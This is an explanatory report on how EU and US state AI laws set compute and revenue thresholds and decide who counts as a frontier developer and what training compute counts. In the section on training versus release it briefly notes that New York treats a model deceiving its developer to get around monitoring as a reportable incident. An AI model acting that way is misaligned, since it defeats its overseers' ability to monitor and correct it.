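# Defining AI developers, training runs and deployments for compute and capability reporting thresholds

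## What a reporting threshold counts

A reporting threshold is a level of some measured quantity above which the law requires a company, or anyone else it covers, to report to an authority or publish something. Regulators used thresholds before AI was a concern. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and the European Union places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites both as precedents for thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train an AI model. The EU's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois all contain training compute thresholds.

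The three American laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The test depends on whether those operations are counted for one model, one company or one corporate group, so a developer can meet one test and miss another with the same amount of computing.

### The parts of a threshold rule

The platform rule is simple, so its parts are easy to see. The unit, the thing the rule counts as one, is a platform. The quantity is active users. An aggregation rule determines which amounts are added together before the comparison. Here it adds users across the whole Union, so a platform with 5 million users in each of ten member states exceeds the threshold. The time window is a month, with the monthly counts averaged. The cut-off is 45 million. A working rule also needs a sixth part, the evidence required, which is the figure the regulated party must report and whatever must support it.

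The AI Act's main threshold has the same parts. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online text, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used for its training is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations. The unit is the model and the quantity is operations. The aggregation rule is "cumulative", which means that later training and some data generation count along with the first large run. The window opens at the start of that run and does not reset each year, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat all further development by the provider, before and after release, as part of the same model. A model trained with exactly 10^25 operations does not meet the threshold, because the total must be greater than that number.

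The American state laws apply two thresholds in sequence. California's statute, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, first defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose one) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. The statute then defines large frontier developers as those whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The second threshold applies to a company rather than a model, measures dollars rather than operations, and adds a time window.

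The rules differ most in the evidence they require. A provider that notifies the Commission must give its compute estimate in operations, to two significant figures, and describe how it made the estimate. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with names, addresses, owners and contact persons. The Act does not require a figure for computation, though the supervising office may prescribe further contents.

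### Models, training and operations

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement that engineers call the architecture. Training changes the numbers. A computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output falls from the target, shifts the parameters slightly so as to shrink the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. Every addition or multiplication along the way is one operation. Most of them are floating-point operations, the computer's way of doing arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts, hence the abbreviation FLOP. Training compute is the total for the whole process. (The state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act mentions only the second kind. Heim and Koessler advise plain "operations", in case training practice changes.)

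This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the measure of processor speed that chip makers advertise. A training threshold counts the operations a developer has used to train a model. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9×10^20 operations if it runs for a week. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need roughly a year to reach 10^26, and longer in practice because chips seldom work at their rated speed.

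Pre-training is the first stage of training and has usually been by far the largest. The model acquires its general abilities by learning from broad data, which a language model does by predicting the next piece of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training shifts the parameters towards answers that score well. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher, which passes on some of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's computation. Each law's aggregation rule determines which stages count towards the total.

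A model is also distinct from the product that people use. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything beyond them, such as the interface through which other software reaches the model, or its calls to other models. GPT-4 is a model in this sense and ChatGPT is a system. They add that the boundary between the two is unsettled, and the statutes do little to clarify it. California's, for example, defines an artificial intelligence *model* as "an engineered or machine-based *system*" of a certain kind. The distinction matters for counting because training produces a model, so a total of training operations most naturally belongs to a model rather than a system. A system may contain several models and share any of them with thousands of other systems.

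### Why lawmakers chose computation

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, and they could have based the thresholds directly on that. Heim and Koessler, who made the early case for using training compute while at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, base much of their argument on timing. Testing abilities requires an existing model, and counting users requires a released product. The AI Act does hold a user count in reserve. Annex XIII, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A figure for training compute is available much earlier, because a large run uses tens of thousands of chips and costs many millions of dollars, so a developer works out its size before starting.

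The EU's legislators relied on the same fact. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of the relevant passage in the Act's preamble, refers to "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". The European Commission concludes from this that a provider should estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify within two weeks. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life.

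The other main argument is that outsiders can check the figure. Developers often rent their chips, and the company renting them out can measure a customer's use without seeing the architecture or the training data, whereas an outside test of abilities may need access to sensitive details of the model. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because a record of a customer's chip use does not by itself show how the operations divide among that customer's models, which must be verified when the threshold applies to each model.

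Training runs that use more computation also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a final run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. These estimates assume what they call an optimistic price and exclude staff and experiments. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and small firms. However, the computation that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips had been doubling every 2.1 years, so the threshold exempts fewer of them each year. On that trend, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $35 million in 2026.

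All of this matters little unless computation is related to risk, and the case for that link is weaker, as its proponents admit. The link has three steps. First, more computation lowers a model's loss (its average error on the training task) in fairly regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Second, lower loss tends to go with greater ability, but unevenly, since larger models did worse for a while on some tasks and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Third, greater ability tends to go with greater risk, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can cope with an attack. Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

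Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that this crudeness counts against such thresholds, and that they may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold should serve only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations should then decide what precautions each model needs. That answer seems right for a duty to report, since a false alarm requires only a notification and some staff time. It is less convincing when the same threshold triggers heavier duties. In the EU, a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must also evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act lets the provider argue that its model lacks the capabilities presumed of it, but the provider bears the burden of proof.

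The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time. Better algorithms get the same ability from fewer operations, which is a reason to lower a threshold, while cheaper chips and a better understanding of which models are harmless are reasons to raise it. Models are also growing, so a threshold set above every known model does not stay above them all. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10^26 operations, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that large. But the computation behind leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace a developer at 10^25 in mid-2024 would reach 1.6×10^26 two years later.

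Heim and Koessler's 2024 argument for counting only pre-training has probably held up less well than the rest of their case. They made it partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as many operations as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The more computation developers put into reinforcement learning, the less a pre-training total indicates about the finished model. The AI Act and the state laws also count later training.

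### One parent company, two laboratories

Suppose a parent company owns two laboratories, and each of them trains one model with 6×10^25 operations. The law sets a cut-off of 10^26.

If the unit is the model, the comparison takes place twice and comes out the same way both times: 6×10^25 is less than 10^26, and nobody reports. If the unit is the corporate group, and the aggregation rule adds up the training of all its models, the total is

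6×10^25 + 6×10^25 = 1.2×10^26,

and the parent has to report. No chip has run a second longer.

Using the group as the unit does not guarantee that result. If a rule compares only the group's largest model with the cut-off, the figure is again 6×10^25. A rule could instead add up the compute for everything the group trains in a calendar year. But if one laboratory finishes in December and the other begins in January, each year's total is 6×10^25 and no report is required.

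Which version is better depends on what the report is for. Two models trained with 6×10^25 operations each do not together have the abilities of one trained with 1.2×10^26, so the argument from scaling laws supports counting compute per model. The group's total measures resources, which is useful to a government that wants to know who could train a much larger model next year, but it is a poor guide to what either existing model can do.

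The three state laws count computation separately for each model and include affiliates only when totaling revenue. In the example, neither laboratory would therefore be a frontier developer, even if the parent earned $50 billion a year. In the EU, each model's computation is six times the 10^25 cut-off, so each needs its own notification if it is to go on the market there.

### The thresholds in December 2026

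The cut-offs differ in legal force as well as in size. The lowest, 10^23, comes from the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, and indicates whether a model is a general-purpose AI model. The Commission chose it as typical of models with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside this category even at 10^24, while a smaller model with unusually general abilities can fall inside it. The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself, and the amendments of July 2026 kept it, though the Commission can change it. In the state laws, 10^26 is part of a definition that has no exception for a large model that turns out to be harmless.

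The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give models on the market before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Illinois legislature sent its bill to the governor on 26 June 2026. The bill has the same starting date as New York's act, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

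| Jurisdiction | Cut-off | Unit | Quantity | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | more than 10^23 FLOP | model that generates language, or images or video from text | training compute | 2 August 2025 |
| EU, systemic risk | more than 10^25 FLOP | model | cumulative training compute | 2 August 2025 |
| California | more than 10^26 operations | model | training compute, later training included | 1 January 2026 |
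| | more than $500 million | frontier developer with its affiliates | gross revenue, preceding calendar year | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | same two cut-offs | as in California | as in California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | same two cut-offs | closely tracks California | closely tracks California | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

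## Who counts as the developer

The law counts training operations for each model, but reporting duties fall on a person or an organization. It therefore has to attribute the model to someone before any duty applies. California, New York and Illinois attribute it to whoever trained it, and the European Union to whoever places it on the market under their own name. A company that trains its own models and sells them under its own brand meets both tests. The tests give different results when one company trains a model for another, when several companies train it together, or when the trainer never releases it.

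The state laws then add the developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, and the total determines how much the developer has to do.

### Training a model and releasing it

In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. That person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computation to put the model above 10^26 operations.

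The condition about intention means that a laboratory can be a frontier developer before its training run reaches the threshold. Suppose a laboratory starts a run that it plans to take to 1.5×10^26 operations, and after a week it has used 2×10^24. The statutes define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so this model does not yet qualify, but the laboratory is already a frontier developer because it intends to use more than that. If it cancels the run at 4×10^25, it has not used the required amount and no longer intends to, so on a literal reading it stops being a frontier developer. A laboratory that plans to use 8×10^25 operations and later decides to continue to 1.1×10^26 becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision.

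The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed (the text that left the first chamber), covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model and does not mention intention. A run's planned total probably still counts, because no run has passed 10^26 operations when it is initiated, and the word "initiates" would otherwise have no effect. But a laboratory in the first week of a run could argue more easily in Illinois than in New York that it is not yet covered.

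Whether an entity counts as a developer during training matters because some reportable incidents can happen before release. For example, the text published by the New York State Senate includes incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider is a person or public body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever it is based. Training a model is not enough to make someone a provider, so a laboratory that trains a model with 3×10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research is a frontier developer in California but not a provider in the EU.

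Taken literally, the definition would mean that nobody is a provider before release. But a company may have to notify before training is complete under the Commission's guidelines. The definition and the guidelines are consistent only if a company that plans to release a model in the Union already counts as its provider while training it.

A licence can also change who the provider is. Suppose a Canadian laboratory licenses a model to a Japanese software company, which builds it into a product that it sells in France. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the Canadian laboratory is the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the Union. If it has, the Japanese company is the provider, even though it did not train the model. This ensures that someone is responsible for every general-purpose model in a product sold in the Union, but the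 provider may have to document a training process without having the records.

A licence cannot have that effect under the state laws, because they treat whoever trained the model as its developer. This rule is weak when a model is sold. If a laboratory trains a model with 2×10^26 operations, sells the weights and closes, the buyer is not the developer, because it did not train the model. New York requires a large frontier developer to renew its ownership disclosure when a frontier model changes hands, but the state's definition of a frontier developer does not include owners. A merger causes less trouble, because the surviving company ordinarily takes over the obligations of the company it absorbs.

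### Contract training, consortia and repositories

| Situation | Provider in the EU | Frontier developer under the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| A client orders a model from a contractor and releases it under its own name | the client | the contractor, and perhaps the client |
| A consortium trains a model and releases it | usually the coordinator, sometimes the consortium itself | in New York and Illinois, the members as a group; less certain in California |
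| A company uploads its own model to another firm's repository | the company | the company |

The developer is easy to identify when another firm hosts the model in a repository. The host has not trained the model, and the Commission's guidelines state that the provider is the company that developed and uploaded it. If the host trains the model further, it may become a downstream modifier.

Contract training makes the developer harder to identify. Suppose a bank with $10 billion in revenue hires a specialist firm with $50 million in revenue to train a model with 2×10^26 operations, and the bank then releases the model under its own name. In the EU, the bank is the provider. Under the American state statutes, the specialist has plainly trained a frontier model. The bank may have "initiated the training" by ordering it, and arguably used the computation by paying for it, but the statutes do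 not specify whether that is enough. If it is not, the only frontier developer is the specialist, whose revenue is too low to make it a large frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a safety framework for the model.

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal bill by the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), defines a developer more narrowly, as whoever both determines the objectives of the training and "performs or directs" the training, fine-tuning or release. The bank would qualify if it set the objectives, but a specialist that only carried out the bank's instructions would not.

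Whether a consortium counts as a developer can depend on the definition of "person". Suppose three companies each contribute 4×10^25 operations to a single model, for a total of 1.2×10^26. The state laws attribute computation to the person who used it, and none of the three companies has used more than 10^26 operations. But New York and Illinois define "person" to include a joint venture, a syndicate and a "group of persons acting in concert", so the three companies together are one person that has used 1.2×10^26 operations. California's list of definitions does not include "person", so the same argument has less support there.

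The definition leaves open whose revenue counts. If the three companies have revenues of $200 million each and count together as one person, that person has $600 million in revenue and is a large frontier developer. If the same companies instead set up a new company to develop the same model, and none of them controls it, the new company may have no revenue and no affiliates.

New York's definition of "person" also excludes government bodies. It lists private forms of organization, ending with "any other nongovernmental organization" or group, and Illinois uses nearly the same words. A federal laboratory that trains a frontier model is therefore not a frontier developer in either state, but a private contractor that trains one for a government department is. By contrast, the AI Act expressly includes public authorities and agencies among possible providers.

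New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, and the Empire AI consortium, a research computing partnership there. A Massachusetts university doing identical research gets no exemption if its model is deployed or operating in New York.

### Affiliates and control

Under the New York act and the Illinois bill, a frontier developer that is not large must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Illinois bill adds protections for whistleblowers. Only a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, summarize its risk assessments, and file a disclosure statement.

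The main fines also depend on size. Both texts set them at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and apply them only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident has broken the law, but the attorney general cannot seek these fines from it. Whether a developer faces them can therefore depend on whether it has a rich affiliate.

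The three laws define an affiliate as a person who controls the developer, is under its control, or is under common control with it, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". Suppose company A owns 60% of company B, and B owns 60% of laboratory C. A's economic share in C is only 36% (0.6×0.6), but A controls B and B controls C, so all three are affiliates of one another. If an investment fund controls both a laboratory and a supermarket chain with $3 billion in revenue, the two are under common control, and the chain's revenue counts towards the laboratory's total. The controlling person can also be an individual, such as a founder with several companies.

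None of the laws sets a minimum stake for control. The law firm Steptoe writes that California's affiliates could include "major investors", but a major investor qualifies only if it controls the laboratory. The statutory wording closely follows the definition of an affiliate in US securities regulation, where control means the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, by contract or otherwise. A court might well adopt that meaning, which depends on the facts of each case.

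Whether one company controls another depends heavily on the test used, as other rules show. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino rules, which require companies to notify the US authorities of large mergers, a company controls a corporation if it holds 50% or more of the voting securities or has a contractual right to designate at least half of the directors. IFRS 10, the international accounting standard on consolidated accounts, sets no percentage. An investor has control if it has power over the activities that most affect a company's returns, stands to gain or lose from those returns, and can use its power to affect them. In one of the standard's examples, an investor with 48% of the votes has control when thousands of others hold the rest and none has more than 1%. Ball's draft bill sets the lowest bar: 25% of the voting interests, the right to appoint a majority of the board, or any other "controlling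 influence".

Suppose a laboratory has trained a frontier model and had $300 million in revenue last year. A company with $20 billion in revenue owns part of the laboratory and has a share of the votes equal to its ownership stake.

| Owner's stake | Ball's draft bill | Hart-Scott-Rodino rules | IFRS 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | large | large | large, in the ordinary case |
| 50% | large | large | depends on the other half and any agreements |
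| 30% | large | not large, unless the owner can name half of the board | usually not large |

The tests differ most when two companies each own half of the laboratory. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino rules, both companies control it, so the revenue of both would count. Under IFRS 10, neither company controls it alone if every important decision needs the agreement of both. Only the laboratory's own $300 million in revenue would then count, so it would not be large.

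Whether an owner with 30% of the votes controls a company under IFRS 10 depends on the other shareholders. That owner has a majority at any meeting where less than 60% of the votes are cast. Turnout that low is plausible in a listed company with scattered shareholders, but much less so in a private laboratory with a handful of professional investors, who attend meetings and negotiate their rights in advance.

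Microsoft, for example, announced in October 2025 that it held roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, counting all convertible interests as shares. That is well below the Hart-Scott-Rodino threshold but slightly above Ball's 25%, although his test counts votes and the announced figure measures ownership. Whether Microsoft counts as an affiliate doesn't affect OpenAI's own status. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the large developers that must register with New York by 1 January 2027, and a company with more than $500 million in revenue of its own needs no affiliate to reach the cut-off. Affiliation wouldn't make Microsoft a frontier developer either, because the laws add up affiliates' revenue but not their training, so Microsoft's status depends on what it has trained itself.

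The missing percentage therefore matters only for a frontier developer whose own revenue is $500 million or less. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations require about $70 million in chip rental, so such a company has probably raised a lot of outside money. The vague definition thus causes trouble for the developers most likely to have a powerful investor. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to write a coverage memorandum that records, among other things, their affiliates' revenue. Until a court or regulator defines control, the memorandum should also state which definition the company used.

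### Five hundred million dollars in the preceding year

The revenue test uses a completed calendar year. Steptoe's summary refers to the preceding fiscal year, but the statute specifies the calendar year, which matters for a company whose fiscal year ends in June. Suppose a frontier developer with no affiliates has $400 million in revenue in 2026, passes $500 million for 2027 in September, and finishes that year with $750 million. It does not count as large at any time in 2027. It becomes large on 1 January 2028 and remains so throughout 2028, even if its sales collapse in February.

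The delay can be long for a fast-growing company. Suppose a company earns $10 million in January 2026 and $5 million more each month, reaching $65 million in December. Companies often announce annualized revenue, which in December would be 12 × $65 million = $780 million. The calendar-year total is only $450 million, so the company is not large in 2027. If monthly revenue keeps growing at the same pace, the company earns $1.17 billion during 2027 before it becomes large.

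Suppose a new company with no revenue and $2 billion from investors trains a model with 3×10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer in all three states, but it is not large unless one of its investors controls it and has enough revenue. If a company with $20 billion in revenue owns 55% of the new company, the new company is large from the start. In the EU, neither revenue nor ownership matters. The model is at 30 times the 10^25 cut-off, so the company has the full set of systemic-risk duties if it places the model on the market there.

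The statutes do not specify whose revenue from the preceding year counts when a developer is acquired mid-year. Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue buys a small frontier developer in June 2027. The developer becomes a large frontier developer on the day the sale closes if its current affiliates count, but not until January 2028 if only its affiliates from the preceding year count. The first reading seems more natural, since the definition describes the developer's present status and uses the preceding year only to measure revenue. Under that reading, a developer could need a published safety framework within hours of a sale.

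Sales inside a group cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a laboratory has $300 million in revenue and its parent has $250 million, for a total of $550 million. If $80 million of the laboratory's revenue came from selling services to the parent, consolidated accounts would cancel those sales and show $470 million. The statutes refer to gross revenues and do not mention cancellation, which favors the higher figure. The difference doesn't matter for the largest companies, but it decides whether a group near the cut-off exceeds it.

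### Regulating the company instead of the model

New York's original law measured a developer's size by its spending on computation, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced that measure with revenue. Both versions still start with a model when defining who counts as a developer, though some writers would start with the company.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that rules should apply to large AI developers themselves, regardless of the properties of any one model or how people use it. They think frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs. It makes sense to regulate drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas much of financial regulation applies to the whole institution because a failure elsewhere in a bank can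 make one of its products risky overnight.

Much of their case rests on risks that do not come from any single model. A developer might lose a valuable algorithm to a foreign government through poor security, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a company has a powerful autonomous agent with no dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Testing each model separately could miss what the two can do together, and a rule for models above a threshold might not cover the weaker one.

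The proposal also avoids having to decide when a model is new. Developers often fine-tune, combine and adapt existing models, so a rule that requires a report for each new model must specify how much change makes a model new. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that two models that differ by a small amount of fine-tuning will often behave alike, so applying every requirement to both may be wasteful. It suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families". Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, a company could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or deploying. It could also have to report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

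Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on a defined kind of AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They also list several variants. The trigger could count only spending on computation, or it could require either kind of spending, or both. A hybrid could cover any company that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations and spends above a certain amount each year. The state laws come close to that hybrid, with revenue in place of spending. These laws identify the developer by its model, but some of the duties they impose concern the company, such as its internal governance and security practices.

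Spending and revenue identify different companies. If the new laboratory described earlier, with $2 billion from investors and no revenue, spends $1.2 billion this year, the billion-dollar trigger covers it, but the state laws treat it as small. If an industrial group with $50 billion in revenue spends $150 million on AI and trains one model just above 10^26, the state laws treat it as large, but the billion-dollar trigger doesn't cover it. Spending seems the better measure of who is working at the frontier, though revenue is better evidence of who can afford to meet the reporting requirements.

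The time window matters as much as the amount. Ball's later draft bill keeps the $1 billion figure but counts a laboratory's spending over the preceding 36 months, combined with that of its affiliates. A laboratory that spends $900 million every year never meets the original annual trigger, but at $75 million a month it meets the draft bill's trigger in its fourteenth month. The later version also covers much smaller laboratories, since a steady spender needs only about $333 million a year to reach $1 billion in 36 months.

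Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such a trigger would need fewer updates than a computation threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. The same companies may well stay at the frontier, but their spending can still rise quickly. At Heim and Koessler's growth rates, the computation used in a leading run grows fourfold a year and the amount a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so the cost of a leading run rises almost threefold a year. A laboratory whose spending grew at that rate would go from $350 million to $1 billion in a year. A fixed dollar threshold can therefore go out of date too, although legislators will probably find that easier to notice than an outdated computation threshold.

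A company could divide its spending among several legal entities to keep each one below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with this before. Courts can look through a sham company to its owners, labor law can treat connected firms as a single employer, and banking regulation has tests for common control. They add that only a few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so an attempt to hide one would be conspicuous. This is a good answer to crude evasion, but a weaker one for an openly held stake of 30% or 50%, where the tests give different results. Their sample wording has no affiliate clause. The draft bill adds one with the 25% figure, which suggests that a company-based rule cannot leave this question to the courts.

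A spending trigger also needs to define what the money is for. Their sample covers work meant to produce models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", where that aim is express or foreseeable. A company could dispute almost every part of this, as well as how much of a shared data center, or of an engineer's time split between two projects, belongs to the covered research. Ball's draft bill makes the accounting more precise. It counts spending that US accounting rules recognize and that is "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, excluding general overhead. Auditors are used to allocating costs, and it is easier to find someone who can check a research budget than someone who can check a count of operations. But companies could still dispute which spending counts, just as they could dispute which operations count under a compute trigger.

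Ball and Ramakrishnan take most seriously the objection that their approach would miss dangerous models from small developers. If the ability to help design a biological weapon becomes cheap, companies far below $1 billion will be able to produce it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks, and that society would still need to understand the most advanced systems. This supports covering large companies but leaves open what to do about small ones, for which they admit they have no very good answer. They mention a separate regime for companies behind the frontier, if there are few enough of them, and heavy investment in defending critical infrastructure. They also consider restricting possession of powerful models, but they regard this as a threat to personal liberty and doubt it would work without close international coordination.

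A computation threshold shares this weakness to some extent, since a small model can also be dangerous. But it covers any model above the threshold, no matter who trained it, while a billion-dollar spending trigger can miss a model that was cheap to train. By Heim and Koessler's figures, renting chips for a run of 3×10^26 operations costs about $210 million. A company could train such a model every year, spend far less than $1 billion, and never have to report under the spending trigger.

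## Which computation counts towards a model's total

Building a model takes many kinds of computation besides the run that produces its weights. Engineers try methods that fail, have other models write training text, train a separate model to score answers, and test the finished model. A threshold rule has to include or exclude each of these, and that choice can determine whether a developer near the threshold exceeds it.

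The annex to the European Commission's guidelines has the most detailed list of what to count. Its general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of compute to include and exclude. Under California's statute, in the text from Counsel Stack, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications".

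Two documents explain more of the reasoning but have no legal force. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, published the brief *Measuring Training Compute* in 2024. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues wrote *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025) as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Commission's guidelines depart from their advice in places.

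### One ledger, three totals

A hypothetical laboratory keeps this record for a new model, which it distilled from a teacher model. The synthetic data is text that other models wrote and the laboratory has not published.

| Activity | Operations, in units of 10^25 |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.9 |
| Training the teacher | 6.0 |
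| Failed runs | 0.5 |

If only the training of the model itself counts, the total is 8.0 + 1.5 = 9.5. Adding the synthetic data makes it 10.4, and adding everything upstream makes it 16.9. A threshold of 10^26 is 10.0 in these units, so the model exceeds it under only the last two rules.

Under California's statute, the first 9.5 clearly counts. Whether the laboratory is a frontier developer depends on whether the computation used to generate the synthetic data also counts, and the statute does not mention synthetic data. The words "shall include" allow for activities beyond those listed, but a company could fairly argue that generating a data set is not part of a training run.

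All three totals are far above the EU's 10^25 cut-off, but for a laboratory working at a tenth of this scale they would be 0.95, 1.04 and 1.69 times 10^25. The guidelines include the synthetic data but exclude the teacher and the failed runs, so the laboratory's total would be 1.04×10^25 and it would have to notify.

The EU counts fewer kinds of compute towards its lower threshold of 10^23, which indicates whether a model is general-purpose. The guidelines include only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which excludes generating synthetic data. At a thousandth of the ledger's scale, the model's own training comes to 9.5×10^22, so the model stays below the threshold. A model with the same proportions near the higher EU threshold can exceed it, because synthetic data counts there.

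### What each text includes

| Activity | EU guidelines, cumulative total | California | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Fine-tuning | counts | counts | not named, presumably counts | counts |
| Reinforcement learning | not named, counts under the general rule | counts | not named, presumably counts | counts |
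| Private synthetic data | counts, with discarded samples | not mentioned | not mentioned | excluded if other models could reuse it |
| Public synthetic data | excluded | not mentioned | not mentioned | excluded |
| Merged weights | count | not mentioned | count if the parts then train together | count, with any shared base once |
| Training a teacher | excluded | not mentioned | not mentioned | excluded |
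| Training a reward model | excluded | not mentioned | not mentioned | excluded, unless the two models train each other |
| Failed experiments | excluded | not mentioned | excluded | excluded |
| Evaluations | excluded | not mentioned | not mentioned | excluded by its general test |
| Recomputation | excluded | not mentioned | excluded | not mentioned |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also relies on a cumulative total. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as at least 10^26 operations, whereas California's is more than 10^26. Separate ministry guidelines list what to count. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), the draft guidelines cover the components of the total, how to calculate it and when to assess it. The Korean duties apply only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology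 and is capable of broad, material effects on life, safety and fundamental rights.

### Training the model itself

Nobody disputes that pre-training and fine-tuning count towards a model's total. Reinforcement learning is slightly harder to classify, because only the weight updates change the model, but generating the answers used for each update can take far more computation than the update itself.

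Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4×10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on the result, so a rule that counted only weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

Under this test, computation therefore counts towards a model's total if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. The computation used to generate AlphaGo Zero's self-play games meets the second condition, because the games suited that program at that stage of its training and would have been much less useful to another program.

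The Commission's general rule leads to the same result, since the generated answers contribute to the model's capabilities. California's statute names reinforcement learning without splitting it into parts, and the natural reading includes the whole process. It is less clear whether the narrower EU total for the 10^23 test includes the computation used to generate answers, because it is debatable whether generating an answer contributes "directly" to an update.

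### Synthetic data

The EU guidelines count the operations used to generate private synthetic data, including samples that the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the operations used to generate all 100 count, because the developer could not have found the best 10 without generating the rest.

That detail can determine whether a model reaches a reporting threshold. If the laboratory in the ledger kept one sample in ten and counted only the computation used to generate those, its synthetic data computation would fall from 0.9 to 0.09 and its total from 10.4 to 9.59.

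However, the guidelines exclude failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. The two provisions are easy to apply at the extremes, where rejecting weak answers from a working process is selection and abandoning a whole method is a failed experiment. But a developer that drops eight of its ten data-generation methods halfway through a project could describe this as either selection or failed experiments.

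Public synthetic data is exempt because it may be indistinguishable from other public text, so a developer that collects web pages cannot know which of them a model generated or how many operations that took. The drawback is that the total depends on whether the data is public. If the laboratory published its data set, the 0.9 would arguably no longer count and the total would return to 9.5, even though the model's abilities would be the same.

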